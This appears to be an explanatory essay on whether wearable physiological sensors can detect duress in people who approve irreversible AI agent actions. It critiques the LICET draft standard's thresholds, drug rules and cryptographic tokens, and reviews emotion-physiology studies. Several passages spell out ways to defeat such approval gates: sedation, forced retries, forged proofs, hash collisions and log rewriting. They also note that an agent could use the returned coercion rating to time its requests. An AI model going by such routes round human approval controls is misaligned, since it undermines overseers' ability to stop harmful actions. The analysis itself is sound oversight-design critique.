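# Can physiological signals reliably tell whether a human overseer is under duress?

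## Duress, bodily arousal and the approval gate

An AI agent is a program that can carry out tasks, such as sending a payment, changing a medication dose or reconfiguring part of a power grid, without a person taking each step. Some of these actions are irreversible, so designers add an approval gate, which holds such an action until a named human approves it. This arrangement depends on the human being free to refuse. *LICET*, a proposed technical standard (Pereira, 2026), would therefore have the approver wear sensors, and would block the action when signals from the heart, the skin and other parts of the body suggest duress. Duress here means a threat from someone else that makes a person approve what they would otherwise refuse.

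Suppose an agent asks the engineer who looks after a hospital group's computer systems to approve permanently erasing a set of backups. She is at home with two men who forced their way in an hour ago, and one of them is upstairs with her husband and children. She reads the request, fully understands it, and approves it.

Crimes of this kind predate AI agents. OSAC's *Kidnapping*, a guide from the US State Department's Bureau of Diplomatic Security, defines "tiger kidnapping" as taking a hostage to make somebody perform a task, such as opening the vault of the bank where they work. In Ireland in 2015, criminals seized an armoured-truck employee's family and made him steal cash from his truck during his route. Criminals may use the same method to steal digital assets. IBTimes UK's *Crypto Home Invasion* (2026) describes a night-time raid in northern France in which attackers tied up a family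 and beat the father; investigators are looking into a cryptocurrency motive.

A conventional approval gate would let the engineer's approval through. *EP Authorization Receipts* (2026), another draft standard, specifies a record that lets an outsider confirm that an authorized human approved a specific action, exactly once. The engineer's approval would meet all of these conditions.

To catch the engineer's case from bodily signals, a monitoring system has to work backwards from a sensor reading to establish that a man threatened her. The threat frightens her, and her fear sets off a response in her autonomic nervous system, which runs the heart, glands and blood vessels without deliberate effort. A sensor converts part of that response into a reading, and software classifies the reading as duress or not.

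Each of the four steps from threat to classification can fail. Some people under threat go numb, and many people feel afraid when nobody is threatening them, perhaps because they are about to delete something permanently. Bodies also differ in how they respond. *Multimodal Physiological and Behavioral Measures to Estimate Human States and Decisions* (Neubauer, Schaefer and colleagues, 2020), a review for the US Army, distinguishes people whose skin responds often and keeps responding from people whose skin responds rarely and soon settles. Sensors pick up movement and deep breaths along with any response to fear, and classification fails whenever two different states produce the same reading. Even on the generous assumption that each step works nine times in ten, independently of the others, all four would work together only about two times in three.

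### What counts as duress

The definition requires that another person threatens the overseer and that the overseer approves because of the threat. Kiener's encyclopedia entry *Coercion* similarly defines coercion as the use of force or threats to control a person's actions, and notes that almost all theorists require a person or group behind it, not mere circumstances. A stressful deadline is therefore not duress, and neither is a fever, a night without sleep or excitement about a product launch, because nobody is making the overseer approve. These conditions may well make an approval worse, and an organisation may have good reason to postpone a decision by someone who is ill or exhausted.

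The definition also excludes persuasion, which works by giving reasons, and deception, which works by planting a false belief. Offers are harder to classify. On the usual account, a threat is a proposal to leave someone worse off if they refuse, while an offer is a proposal to leave them better off if they agree, so a bribed approver is corrupt but not under duress. Some philosophers dispute this. Kiener reports Feinberg's example of a millionaire who will pay for a child's life-saving treatment only if the mother has sex with him, which Feinberg counts as coercive even though the millionaire did nothing to cause her situation. The narrower definition, which excludes offers, is more workable for an approval gate because it gives the detector one thing to look for.

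The causal requirement excludes some acts done under threat. Kiener describes a robbery victim who thinks the gun is a fake and hands over the money out of pity. Most theorists would say that no coercion took place, because the threat did not produce the act. Similarly, if the engineer had already decided to erase the backups before the men arrived, her approval would not count as given under duress, though she would be just as terrified. Her employer would still want the alarm. Whether she acted under duress, as defined here, depends on what she would have done without the threat, which electrodes can't measure.

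A test of alertness or comprehension would not reveal the engineer's duress either, because she still weighs her options and picks the least terrible one. According to the official commentary on *Duress* in the Hawaii Revised Statutes, a coerced act still results from the person's "conscious determination".

Criminal courts also consider whether "a person of reasonable firmness" could have resisted, because they have to decide whether to excuse a crime. New Jersey Courts' *Duress* (1982), a model jury instruction, directs jurors to consider the immediacy and gravity of the threatened harm, the seriousness of the crime, who was in danger, and the chances of escape, resistance or official help. These are all facts about the situation. The approval gate's definition of duress is deliberately wider than the law's. American courts have generally held that the threat of losing a job is too slight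 to excuse a crime, but a manager who says "approve this or you're fired" can defeat an approval gate as thoroughly as someone with a weapon.

### A gun, an old secret and a false chairman

An overseer who gives approval because someone in the room is threatening them with a gun clearly meets the definition of duress. This is also the most favourable case for a sensor, because the threat, the fear, the bodily response and the approval all occur within the same few minutes. If bodily signals cannot identify duress here, they are unlikely to do so in other cases.

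Suppose someone learned an approver's secret months ago and has used it to get favours ever since. This is still duress if the approver would otherwise refuse, and on many accounts that holds even if the blackmailer threatens only something lawful, such as reporting a real crime to the police. Courts have found delayed threats difficult. In *State v. Toscano* (1977), which reached the Supreme Court of New Jersey, a chiropractor named Joseph Toscano had signed a false medical report for an insurance fraud. He said the organiser telephoned three times and, in the last call, on a Friday evening, warned that Toscano and his wife would "jump at shadows" when they left by the dark entrance of his building. Toscano completed the form on Saturday and delivered it on Sunday morning. The trial judge contrasted this with taking instructions at gunpoint and refused to let the jury consider duress, because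 Toscano had had time to go to the police.

The higher court in New Jersey reversed the conviction. It held that duress need not involve a threat of immediate injury, and cited a model criminal code's drafters, who had observed that "long and wasting pressure" can break a person's resistance more effectively than an immediate threat. But New York's statute, published by the State Senate as *Duress*, still limits the defence to force or its "threatened imminent use". New Jersey's view is the right one for an approval gate, because a slow threat produces the same bad approval as an immediate one.

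Blackmail may not produce the same pulse as a new threat. On the day of the approval, the blackmailed person may have received no new threat and may have made the same concession several times before. The system also compares each reading with a baseline, taken from the same person at rest. If it takes that baseline during the months of blackmail, the pressure is already part of what it treats as normal. Toscano's fear came to light through his conduct. His work at his daytime job deteriorated so badly that his superior asked him what was wrong, and he explained.

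Toscano's case also shows how hard it is to establish whether someone was under duress, which anyone testing a detector would need to know. Prosecutors suggested that he had signed because he owed gambling debts, and the higher court sent the question back for a jury to decide.

In the third case, the approver is calm but mistaken. IBTimes UK's *Scammers Posed as Chairman of Singapore-Based Firm and Tricked CEO* (2026) describes a chief executive who transferred $36.3 million for a fake acquisition after scammers impersonated the company's chairman on WhatsApp. If the scammers made no threats, the executive was not under duress, and a duress detector would have been correct not to raise an alarm. Even a perfect duress detector would therefore pass an approver who had been misled but not threatened.

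Deception and duress can also occur together. In what OSAC calls virtual kidnapping, a caller falsely claims to be holding a relative, sometimes with an accomplice crying for help in the background. The victim is still under duress, because the caller makes a threat and the victim pays out of real fear.

### The signals

The autonomic nervous system has two main branches. The sympathetic branch prepares the body for action, while the parasympathetic branch slows the heart and supports rest and digestion. Arousal is activation of the body by this system, whatever the cause. Climbing stairs and reading an unwelcome email both produce it.

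Heart rate, the most familiar measure, is affected by both branches, so a faster pulse can mean more sympathetic activity, less parasympathetic activity, or both. Heart rate variability (HRV) is the variation in the time between beats. A common measure of it, RMSSD, is the square root of the average squared difference between successive intervals. For example, intervals of 800, 850 and 810 milliseconds differ by 50 and then 40, which gives an RMSSD of about 45 milliseconds. The published averages that Neubauer and colleagues reproduce range from 19 to 75 milliseconds, with a mean of 42. A reading of 30 might therefore be a sharp drop for one person and normal for another, which is why designers want a personal baseline.

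Electrodermal activity (EDA), or skin conductance, is the change in the skin's electrical conductance caused by sweat glands. It reflects only the sympathetic branch, which makes it a cleaner measure of activation than the pulse. The signal consists of a slowly changing background level and brief rises that usually begin one to four seconds after something new, unpleasant or personally important happens. Such rises also occur one to three times a minute with no identifiable trigger, so a relaxed person may well produce one or more during a one-minute recording at an approval gate.

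Pereira's list adds skin temperature, tremor and breathing. Sympathetic activity narrows blood vessels in the skin, which cools the hands. Tremor is the slight, rapid shaking in everyone's muscles, which a motion sensor can record. Breathing matters partly because a change in it can alter HRV by itself, since the heart speeds up on the in-breath and slows on the out-breath.

Neubauer and colleagues report that heart rate usually rises and HRV falls under stress, but both change in the same way under arousal in general. Fatigue tends to move both in the opposite direction, so a tired engineer under threat might show less change than a rested one. The reviewers consider it nearly impossible to tell from a skin response alone whether it reflects attention, anxiety or anger. They argue that several sensors together can narrow down a mental state that no single sensor could identify, but that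 a skin response can be interpreted only in light of what the person was exposed to at the time. At an approval gate, the software has the text of the request but no record of who is standing behind the laptop.

The closest precedent with a long record is the polygraph, or lie detector, which examiners use to infer from heart rate and other bodily measures whether a person is lying. The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) notes that the states examiners associate with lying, such as fear of being judged deceptive, also arise in people telling the truth.

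### Counting a detector's errors

A duress detector that is 90 per cent accurate can be good or useless. Suppose a detector monitors 1,000 approvals, 100 of them given under duress. These numbers are invented, and they make duress unrealistically common to keep the arithmetic simple.

| | Duress | Free approval | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 80 | 90 | 170 |
| No alarm | 20 | 810 | 830 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

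Sensitivity is the share of true duress cases that the detector flags, which in the table is 80 out of 100, or 80 per cent. The false alarm rate is the share of free approvals that it wrongly flags, here 90 out of 900, or 10 per cent. The base rate is the share of all approvals that are given under duress, here 100 out of 1,000, or 10 per cent. Positive predictive value is the share of alarms that are true duress cases, here 80 out of 170, or 47 per cent. This figure matters most to whoever has to respond to an alarm, and it falls as duress becomes rarer, even if sensitivity and the false alarm rate stay the same.

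The detector classifies 890 of the 1,000 cases correctly, fewer than the 900 it would get right by never raising an alarm.

Sensitivity and the false alarm rate also depend on the alarm threshold. A detector typically produces a score, and somebody has to decide how high it must be to trigger the alarm. A lower threshold catches more duress but also stops more free approvals. To compare detectors without fixing a threshold, researchers plot sensitivity against the false alarm rate at every possible threshold and measure the area under the curve. This area, called the accuracy index, is 0.5 for a detector that performs at chance and 1.0 for a perfect one. It is the probability that a randomly chosen duress case scores higher than a randomly chosen free approval.

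Even when a test has a high index, its users must choose between missing more true cases and raising more false alarms. In a hypothetical example from the National Research Council, a polygraph test with an index of 0.90 could catch 80 per cent of spies while failing 16 per cent of loyal employees. With a higher threshold for failing someone, the same test would fail only 0.4 per cent of loyal employees but catch only 20 per cent of spies.

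## A published design for reading an approver's body: the LICET draft

Pereira's LICET draft describes an approval gate that senses duress, in enough detail for a reader to check whether parts of it would work. The name is Latin for "it is permitted". The document is an Internet-Draft, a working paper circulated through the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes many of the internet's technical standards. Anyone can submit an Internet-Draft, and this one is not an IETF standard. Pereira, of the Brazilian company eColabs, is its only author.

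The first version appeared on 29 June 2026, and a heavily revised second version followed three days later. The second expires on 3 January 2027, and no third had appeared by early December 2026. Pereira also lists a preprint on SSRN, a repository for research papers, along with source code and a public demonstration server. Working code shows that the steps run, but not that frightened people score differently from calm ones. Neither version of the draft reports a test on people, so neither gives a sensitivity or a false alarm rate.

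Pereira uses the term "intent gap" for the lack of any way to verify that an approver is free and mentally competent. He presents LICET as a technical basis for the human oversight that the EU AI Act requires.

### From the agent's request to the token

Suppose the hospital engineer's employer had installed LICET before the two men forced their way into her home. The agent would send the LICET server a description of the action, its own identifier, the name of the target system and the time. The server would then instruct the devices she is wearing to record for at least 60 seconds. Heart rate, RMSSD and blood oxygen are compulsory. Skin conductance is compulsory only at the higher levels of assurance, while skin temperature, tremor and breathing rate are recommended. In Pereira's first version, the recording lasted ten seconds, which at a resting pulse gives about ten heartbeat intervals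 for calculating RMSSD.

She would probably need two devices. On Pereira's list, an Apple Watch records the heart's electrical activity as an electrocardiogram (ECG) but has no skin conductance sensor, so that signal would have to come from a WHOOP 5 band or a Samsung Galaxy Watch 7.

The server first checks that the heartbeat belongs to the approver. The shape of the electrical spike at each heartbeat depends on the heart's anatomy, so it differs between people and stays fairly stable in any one person. Software converts the shape into a list of numbers and compares it with the list the approver enrolled, using cosine similarity, which is 1 when the two lists are proportional and falls as they diverge. The server refuses if the similarity is below 0.85. Pereira leaves the choice of which features to measure to a future standard, so 0.85 has no fixed meaning yet. If most healthy hearts shared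 the chosen features, strangers would pass too. The engineer passes whichever features are chosen, because the heartbeat is her own.

The server next checks skin conductance for evidence that a living person is wearing the device. It converts the reading to a z-score, the number of standard deviations above or below the approver's baseline average, and refuses unless the z-score is above a floor. Pereira gives no value for the floor. With a floor of zero, the server would refuse about half of all calm sessions. Fear tends to raise skin conductance, so a terrified approver would pass this check more easily than a relaxed one. If the device has no skin sensor, the server logs the problem and continues.

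The server then looks for signs that somebody has drugged the approver to hide her fear. The draft has a rule for each of three groups of drugs:

| Drug group | Pattern that makes the server refuse |
|---|---|
| Beta-blockers, such as propranolol | Tremor more than 2 standard deviations below baseline, and heart rate more than 15 per cent above it |
| Anticholinergics, such as atropine | Skin conductance more than 1.5 standard deviations below baseline, RMSSD more than 1 above it, and warmer skin |
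| Opioids, such as fentanyl | Breathing rate more than 2 standard deviations below baseline, warmer skin, and RMSSD below baseline |

The first rule is odd because beta-blockers slow the heart, but the rule detects them only when the approver's heart is racing. It therefore misses doses that keep the heart rate down. The opioid rule depends on breathing rate, which compliant devices are not required to measure. The draft has no rule for alcohol or for sedatives such as benzodiazepines, which can reduce the fear itself.

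The protocol also rejects any approver whose blood oxygen is below 90 per cent, and the server records this as cognitive impairment. This is the protocol's only test of mental competence, so an approver who is drunk or has not slept for two days is still classed as cognitively "normal" if her blood oxygen is high enough.

The last check measures how far her readings lie from her usual calm state. If she passes, the server returns a token to the agent. The token consists of codes that tie the approval to this action at this time and the number of an entry in a permanent log. The response also includes a coercion rating and the reason for any refusal. An agent could use this information to choose a better moment to ask.

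None of the protocol's nine steps has the approver read the request and approve it. As written, an agent could obtain a token for an action its approver had never heard of, provided she was sitting calmly with her devices on. A real deployment would presumably add a screen and a button, but the gate's security would then depend on parts that LICET does not specify. *Authorization Receipts for High-Risk Agent Actions* (Schrock, 2026) defines the EP receipts that would have let the engineer's approval through, and it is much stricter. The approver's software must display the exact action, and she must sign it with a key that the company running the system does not hold.

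### Distance from calm

The final check needs a baseline. The approver records at least five sessions of at least three minutes each, spread over at least three days. She must be calm and at rest, with no exercise in the previous half hour and no stimulants in the previous two hours. The baseline expires after 30 days.

At the moment of approval, the server takes five signals: RMSSD, the background level of skin conductance, the rate of brief skin responses, skin temperature and the strength of tremor. It turns each into a z-score and combines the five into one number, the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how unusual the readings are as a set for this person. If the distance is above 2.5, the server refuses.

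Two signals are enough to show how this works. Suppose that on the engineer's calm days, RMSSD and skin conductance tend to move in opposite directions, with a correlation of −0.6. (These numbers are invented.) If *a* and *b* are the two z-scores and *r* is the correlation, the distance *D* is given by

D² = (a² − 2rab + b²) / (1 − r²)

One evening her RMSSD is 1.5 standard deviations below average and her skin conductance is 1.5 above. Then D² = (2.25 − 2.7 + 2.25) / 0.64, which is about 2.8, so the distance is about 1.7 and she passes. On another evening both signals are 1.5 above average. Now the middle term is positive, D² is 11.25, and the distance is about 3.4, so the server refuses. On a plain graph the two readings would be equally far from her average. The formula gives the second a larger distance because her signals usually move in opposite directions, and that evening both were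 high.

The reading that passes looks more like fear than the one that fails, with lower heart rate variability and more sweat. The formula measures only how rare a reading is among the approver's own calm readings, and does not represent fear or any other state.

With five signals the principle is the same, but a covariance matrix replaces the single correlation. This five-by-five table records how much each signal varies and how each pair varies together. To calculate the distance, the server must invert the matrix, the equivalent of dividing by it.

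### Two checks on the arithmetic

A threshold of 2.5 leaves little room for normal variation in calm people, because the Mahalanobis distance adds up small deviations across all the signals. Once the formula has allowed for correlation, the squared distance is a sum of five squared z-scores, each of which averages 1 in a calm person. A calm approver's squared distance therefore averages 5, and the squared threshold is 6.25. For a single signal, by comparison, only about 1.2 per cent of normally distributed readings lie more than 2.5 standard deviations from the average in either direction.

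If calm readings are normally distributed and the server knows their true average and covariance, the squared distance follows a chi-square distribution with five degrees of freedom. It would exceed 6.25, the square of Pereira's recommended threshold of 2.5, in about 28 per cent of calm sessions. LICET would refuse all of these, even with a perfect baseline. The same threshold would refuse 4.4 per cent of calm sessions with two signals and 10 per cent with three. Pereira doesn't explain the choice of 2.5, and may have relied on an intuition that holds only for one signal.

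Raising the threshold to about 3.9 would reduce these refusals to 1 per cent, but it would also let a threatened approver pass with larger changes in the signals. If the five signals are uncorrelated and a threat shifts all of them by the same amount, each could move by up to 1.1 standard deviations at a threshold of 2.5, and by up to 1.7 at 3.9, without the approver being refused.

The draft sets no limit on attempts, so an approver whom the server refused would probably try again. If the attempts are independent, a calm approver has only about a 2 per cent chance of failing three times in a row. But someone threatening an approver can also make her try again. If each of her attempts had an 80 per cent chance of failing, she would still get through at least once in three attempts about half the time.

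The second check concerns the baseline. The draft allows a minimum of five sessions for five signals, and with one set of readings per session, that is too few for the server to calculate the Mahalanobis distance. The formula divides by the variation in each direction, which fails if any direction has none. For example, two signals measured in two sessions give two points on a graph. A straight line runs through both, and there is no variation at right angles to it. The documentation for the statistics software JMP gives the general rule that the rank of a covariance matrix, meaning the number of independent directions in which the data vary, is at most the number of observations minus one. Five sessions therefore give a rank of at most four, and a five-by-five matrix of that rank has no inverse, which the formula requires.

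With a sixth session, the distance can be calculated but is hardly useful. A covariance matrix estimated from so few points badly understates the variation in some directions, and dividing by these underestimates inflates the distance. Under the same assumptions as before, with independent sessions, about 92 per cent of calm readings would exceed 2.5 after a six-session baseline, and about 69 per cent would still do so after ten sessions.

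An implementer could address these problems by cutting each three-minute session into one-minute pieces, which would give 15 sets of readings. But minutes from the same sitting resemble each other, so they would understate how much a person varies from day to day. Standard statistical methods can also stabilise a matrix of this kind. The draft specifies none of these methods, so two companies that both followed it could reach opposite decisions about the same reading.

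### Who else gets refused

The formula squares every deviation, so it treats unusually low readings the same as unusually high ones. If the signals are uncorrelated, a z-score of 3 or −3 on any one of them is enough for a refusal. An approver could fail because she has been holding a hot mug, has just drunk two coffees, is far more relaxed than usual, or is nervous about the decision itself. The server returns the same refusal code, STATE_ANOMALY, in every case. Pereira defines no refusal code for duress, and the server would have no way to distinguish duress from these other causes.

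People who take prescribed medicines are especially likely to be wrongly refused. Suppose the engineer's doctor puts her on a beta-blocker for migraine a week after she records her baseline. Her tremor falls, and a large enough fall can take her past the distance threshold by itself. If she then hurries upstairs and her heart rate rises 15 per cent above its usual level, she also matches the beta-blocker rule. A colleague taking opioids after surgery could match the opioid rule. Refusal is mandatory whenever a pattern matches, even if the drug was prescribed. Someone who was already taking the medicine when she recorded her baseline would be less likely to be refused, at least until she missed a dose. Some people with chronic lung disease normally have blood oxygen near or below 90 per cent, so the server could repeatedly record them as cognitively impaired.

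The draft also allows a milder response: the system should ask for manual confirmation before accepting an approval if the approver's resting heart rate differs from baseline by more than 15 per cent, or if her skin conductance falls below half its usual level. Pereira does not say who should confirm, and if it is the engineer herself, the men can force her to confirm too.

### What LICET claims about coercion

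Pereira writes that the distance test "does not claim to detect coercion with certainty" and that it aims to make coercion harder. Someone using drugs to hide an approver's fear would have to keep five signals near normal at once, and a doctor, a witness or someone else might notice the attempt.

This argument has some merit. A beta-blocker might steady the engineer's pulse and hands, but it would not stop her sweating, because the nerves that control sweat glands use a chemical messenger that beta-blockers don't affect. Sensors that depend on different nerve pathways are therefore harder to defeat with one drug than a pulse monitor is. The first version also applied the same cut-offs to everybody, so it risked refusing people with naturally fast hearts and passing very fit people under threat. Pereira had admitted this weakness, and the second version corrects it.

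But Pereira goes further, and writes that each added signal "exponentially increases" the complexity of the drugs required. That would be plausible if an attacker had to defeat each signal separately, but a sedative that reduces fear acts on the brain, upstream of all five signals. An attacker also doesn't have to normalise every signal. If the five signals are uncorrelated, and fear moves two of them by two standard deviations each and the other three by one each, the distance is 3.3 and the server refuses. A drug that returned one of the larger and one of the smaller signals to normal would reduce the distance to 2.45, and the approver would pass unless her readings matched a drug rule.

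The difficulty of hiding fear matters only if frightened people who don't hide it usually fail the test. If the engineer would pass without drugs, her captors have no reason to bring any, and LICET makes the attack no harder. The whole design depends on how often such people fail, but the draft doesn't include that measurement. The other safeguards it mentions, such as witnesses and medical supervision, are also missing from her house at night.

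The draft makes much stronger claims elsewhere. A table near the beginning compares LICET with passwords, fingerprints and similar biometrics, passkeys, and digital signatures. The four existing methods get an N under "Coercion-free", and LICET gets a Y. A reader choosing a product from that table would reasonably conclude that LICET establishes that the approver is not being coerced, which the later disclaimer contradicts. LICET's Y under "Cognitively intact" is no better supported, because it depends on the oxygen reading.

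The server also returns a "coercion_risk" value of LOW, MEDIUM or HIGH, which Pereira defines as an assessment of the probability that the approver is under duress. The second version gives no formula for it, but the first set the risk at HIGH for a heart rate above 130 with an RMSSD below 20 milliseconds, at MEDIUM for a heart rate above 100 with an RMSSD below 35, and at LOW otherwise. Under that rule, a captive with a heart rate of 98 would count as low risk however far her RMSSD had fallen, while someone who had run for the phone could easily count as medium risk and be unable to approve anything. Pereira argued that exercise can be distinguished from duress because heart rate variability may be preserved or recover quickly, but gave no data on how often it does.

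The second version drops the rule but keeps the output, so each implementer must invent a way to fill in the field or always return the same value. The rating no longer affects the decision, because the server bases refusals only on the other checks, but it still goes into the permanent log.

Other designers have been more careful. Schrock states that EP receipts do not defeat "a coerced approver" and forbids implementers to claim otherwise. *iProov's experimental HAPS protocol aims to close governance gaps for AI agents* (McConvey, 2026) reports on a proposal in which a provider asserts that a human was present and approved a specific action. That assertion would be true of the engineer, because she is present and does approve.

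### What the cryptography proves

LICET uses cryptography to show that certain sensor readings belong with a certain action, but this isn't evidence about the approver. The server joins the action, the agent's identifier, the target and the time into one string and computes a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anything in the string changes. The draft puts no separators between the fields, so different requests can produce the same string. For example, the action "erase-disk" from agent "12" and the action "erase-disk1" from agent "2" both become "erase-disk12", and they get the same fingerprint if the target and time also match. Adding separators would be an easy fix.

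The server then uses a secret key to compute a second code, an HMAC, from the fingerprint, the time, the heart rate, the blood oxygen level and RMSSD. Anyone with the key and the readings can later confirm that these values belong together. But the code leaves out skin conductance, temperature and tremor, so someone could later change the recorded values of four of the five signals in the distance test without invalidating the code.

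Schrock points out that only someone who holds the secret can verify an HMAC, so an outside auditor can't check the code. For auditors, Pereira adds a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that whoever made it knows a number derived from the HMAC, without revealing that number. The auditor checks the proof against a public key that matches the number, but LICET supplies a new public key with the proof for each approval. Anybody could therefore pick a random number, compute the matching key and produce a valid proof for any action, with no sensor and no approver. The auditor learns only that whoever made the proof knew some number, unless she trusts that it came from an honest server.

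The log has a similar limit. Each entry includes a fingerprint of the one before, so changing one entry alone breaks the chain. But an operator who controls the log can rewrite an old entry and recompute every later fingerprint, and only someone who had kept an earlier copy would notice.

It is also uncertain whether the readings came from a body. Pereira defines four levels of trust in the hardware and says that readings from the lower two, which include ordinary consumer devices that report through a phone app, should not be treated as proof of a genuine measurement. At the top level, secure hardware would authenticate the sensor's measurement directly, but no consumer device offers this yet.

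Even if an implementer fixed all of this and used perfect sensors, the token would prove only that certain readings from the engineer's body accompanied a request to erase certain backups at a certain minute. The inputs include nothing about the men in her house, so no code computed from those inputs can show whether she was acting freely. If her readings fell within the threshold, the log would keep a lasting record of her approval as authorised, perhaps with a coercion risk of LOW, and her employer or a prosecutor could later use it against her.

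## Whether bodily responses distinguish fear from other states

LICET measures how much an approver's readings differ from her own calm readings, but many harmless things can cause a difference. A better detector would look for a combination of heart, skin and breathing changes that occurs only in frightened people. Psychologists have disagreed for about a century over whether such a combination exists.

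### Two accounts of emotion

Paul Ekman and Robert Levenson defend the classical view that fear, anger, sadness, disgust and happiness each have their own pattern of autonomic activity, because each evolved to deal with a different kind of situation. *Emotion Fingerprints or Emotion Populations?* (Siegel, Sands and colleagues, 2018) compares each pattern to a fingerprint. Prints from one finger vary with pressure and sweat, but an examiner can still match them to one person.

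Levenson's own experiments partly supported the idea. According to a Penn State textbook chapter, *Fear, Anxiety, and Stress*, when Americans made fearful faces in a 1990 experiment, their heart rate and skin conductance rose and their fingers cooled. A 1992 experiment compared Americans with the Minangkabau of Indonesia. Heart rate rose by a similar amount in both groups, but skin conductance rose significantly more in the Americans, and neither group's fingers cooled.

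Kreibig (2010), in *Autonomic nervous system activity in emotion*, reviewed 134 publications and found considerable differences between emotions when each emotion was split into subtypes. Separate patterns would be impossible if the sympathetic branch activated all the organs together, as early physiologists thought, but Kreibig notes that later research found separate nerve pathways to separate organs. Siegel and colleagues object that Kreibig counted the most common result for each measure without giving larger studies more weight. Splitting emotions into subtypes also makes the classical view harder to refute, since a researcher can always assign an unexpected result to a new subtype.

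Lisa Feldman Barrett and others take the constructionist view that the nervous system prepares the body for whatever the person is about to do. A frightened person may run, scream, laugh or sit very still, and these actions need different amounts of blood and oxygen. They all count as fear because of the meaning people give them. William James, whom Siegel and colleagues quote, made a similar point in the nineteenth century: "Fear of getting wet is not the same as fear of a bear." The hospital engineer's body may need little more blood and oxygen than on an ordinary day if it is preparing only to sit at a table and press a button, but far more if she is about to run for the stairs.

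*The Hundred-Year Emotion War* (Lindquist, Siegel and colleagues, 2013) sets two requirements for a bodily pattern to identify an emotion. The pattern must be consistent, meaning it occurs every time the emotion does, and specific, meaning it occurs with no other emotion. An approval gate needs both, because an inconsistent fear pattern would miss some frightened approvers and an unspecific one would stop people who are angry or excited.

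### What 202 laboratory studies found

Siegel and colleagues tested the two views on 202 laboratory studies with 8,443 participants. Each study had measured people at rest and again while something such as a film, a piece of music or a hostile experimenter provoked an emotion. The researchers expressed each change in the average reading in standard deviations, with positive numbers for increases. They combined the results in a three-level model, which separates chance variation among participants from differences between measures within a study and from differences between studies. A simpler analysis would wrongly treat heart rate and sweating in the same people as two independent findings.

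Average responses rose for 59.4 per cent of the bodily variables across the emotion categories, so the experiments clearly affected people's bodies. The table gives the average changes for four signals that matter to an approval gate. "Neutral" refers to material the experimenters chose because it should provoke no emotion.

| Average change from rest | Fear | Anger | Happiness | Sadness | Neutral |
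|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart rate | 0.49 | 0.52 | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.21 |
| Brief skin responses | 0.61 | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.15 |
| Background skin conductance | 0.19 | 0.19 | 0.35 | 0.18 | −0.13 |
| Heart rate variability | 0.45 | −0.18 | 0.19 | −0.02 | −0.09 |

Heart rate rises almost equally in fear and anger. Brief skin responses increase in all four emotions, and in disgust as well (0.48). The estimate for heart rate variability (HRV) in fear comes from only five samples with 254 people. It looks distinctive, but the data are compatible with anything from a slight fall to a very large rise. The estimate does not support designing a system to expect HRV to drop whenever someone is afraid.

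These results are discouraging for LICET's choice of signals. Of the five signals in its distance test, only brief skin responses rose reliably during fear. The change in background conductance was too small to distinguish from zero, only one fear study had measured temperature, and the analysis did not cover tremor. Breathing rate showed the largest average change in fear, at 0.91, but it rose even more in anger, and LICET leaves it out of the distance test.

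The averages also hide wide disagreement between studies of the same emotion. For heart rate in fear, about 83 per cent of the variation in results reflected real differences between studies rather than chance. Giesen and McGlynn found a marked rise among 17 people in 1977, but Castaneda and Segerstrom found in 2004 that heart rate and skin responses both fell slightly on average among 97 people. Journals may also have published too few weak or null results. One method of correcting for this reduces the average response to fear across all measures from 0.40 to 0.14, though another reduces it much less.

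A combination of bodily signals might distinguish emotions that no single signal can. Siegel and colleagues tested this with support vector machines, programs that learn to separate two groups. They trained one for each of the 15 pairs among five emotions and the neutral condition. In each round, they trained the programs on nine-tenths of the data and had them classify the remaining tenth.

The programs classified 76 of 241 cases correctly, or 31.5 per cent. Random guessing among the six categories would get about 17 per cent right, but always answering "anger" would get 75 cases right, because 75 of the 241 were anger. The programs did worse on fear, correctly identifying 4 of the 37 fear cases and labelling 11 of the others anger, 8 sadness and 7 disgust. They labelled 16 cases fear in total, 4 of them correctly. For an approval gate meant to detect fear, that is a sensitivity of 11 per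 cent and a positive predictive value of 25 per cent.

Proponents of the classical view can fairly object to this test. Each case was a group average rather than one person's recording, and the researchers had to estimate more than half of the values because few studies measured everything. The 31.5 per cent figure therefore does not predict how well a detector would work on one approver.

Programs trained within a single experiment have done better. Siegel and colleagues cite two experiments, by Stephens and colleagues in 2010 and by Kragel and LaBar in 2013, in which a program told emotions apart. Both used the same films and music, yet the patterns that separated the emotions in one did not match those in the other. A company building an approval gate could therefore train a fear detector that works well on its own volunteers but fails on its customers.

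*Coherence and divergence in autonomic‐subjective affective space* (2023) still describes a "fierce debate" over how closely feelings and bodily responses go together. But a designer who wants to rely on a bodily pattern of fear needs evidence that it holds across groups of people, and the largest of these analyses found none.

### Would a stronger threat reveal the pattern?

Levenson replies that laboratory emotions are too weak. A volunteer watching a frightening film knows that she can leave, and the distinct pattern may appear only when the danger is real. The objection is reasonable because no ethical experiment comes close to what the engineer is going through.

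Siegel and colleagues could test only indirectly whether the mildness of laboratory fear explained the results, because too few studies had recorded how frightened people felt. They instead rated how rigorously each study had provoked its emotion, and found that the rating made no detectable difference to the fear results. But a rigorous experiment can still provoke only mild fear, so mildness remains a possible explanation. The type of participant mattered more, although it accounted for only about 4 per cent of the unexplained variation. Heart rate and breathing barely changed in students but rose considerably in members of the public.

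Hoemann, Khan and colleagues (2020) tested this outside the laboratory in *Context-aware experience sampling reveals the scale of variation in affective experience*. Fifty-two people wore heart and movement sensors for eight hours a day over about 14 days. When the interval between their heartbeats changed by more than about 167 milliseconds while they were sitting or standing still, their phones prompted them to report how they felt. For someone with a pulse of 70, that means a rise to about 87 or a drop to about 59.

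The researchers then used a program to group each person's heart readings into recurring patterns, without reference to what that person had reported. The 46 people with enough data had between three and eight patterns each. No pattern was specific to one emotion. One participant, who had four patterns, used "tired", "calm", "uncomfortable" and "bored" for events in all of them, and the typical pattern covered nearly half the scale from unpleasant to pleasant. These were real emotions in real circumstances, which weakens Levenson's reply. But they were mostly ordinary emotions, and the sensors did not record sweating, so the study could have missed a pattern specific to terror.

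If Levenson is right that terror has a pattern milder fear lacks, the classical theory survives, but the gate becomes harder to build. To find the pattern and set an alarm threshold, a manufacturer would need recordings of terrified people, and it cannot ethically terrify people to get them. It would have to calibrate the gate with films, mild electric shocks and public speaking, which on Levenson's account are too weak to produce the pattern. People's watches may eventually record some real crimes, but there would be few such recordings, and someone would still have to establish what happened in each, which was difficult in Toscano's case.

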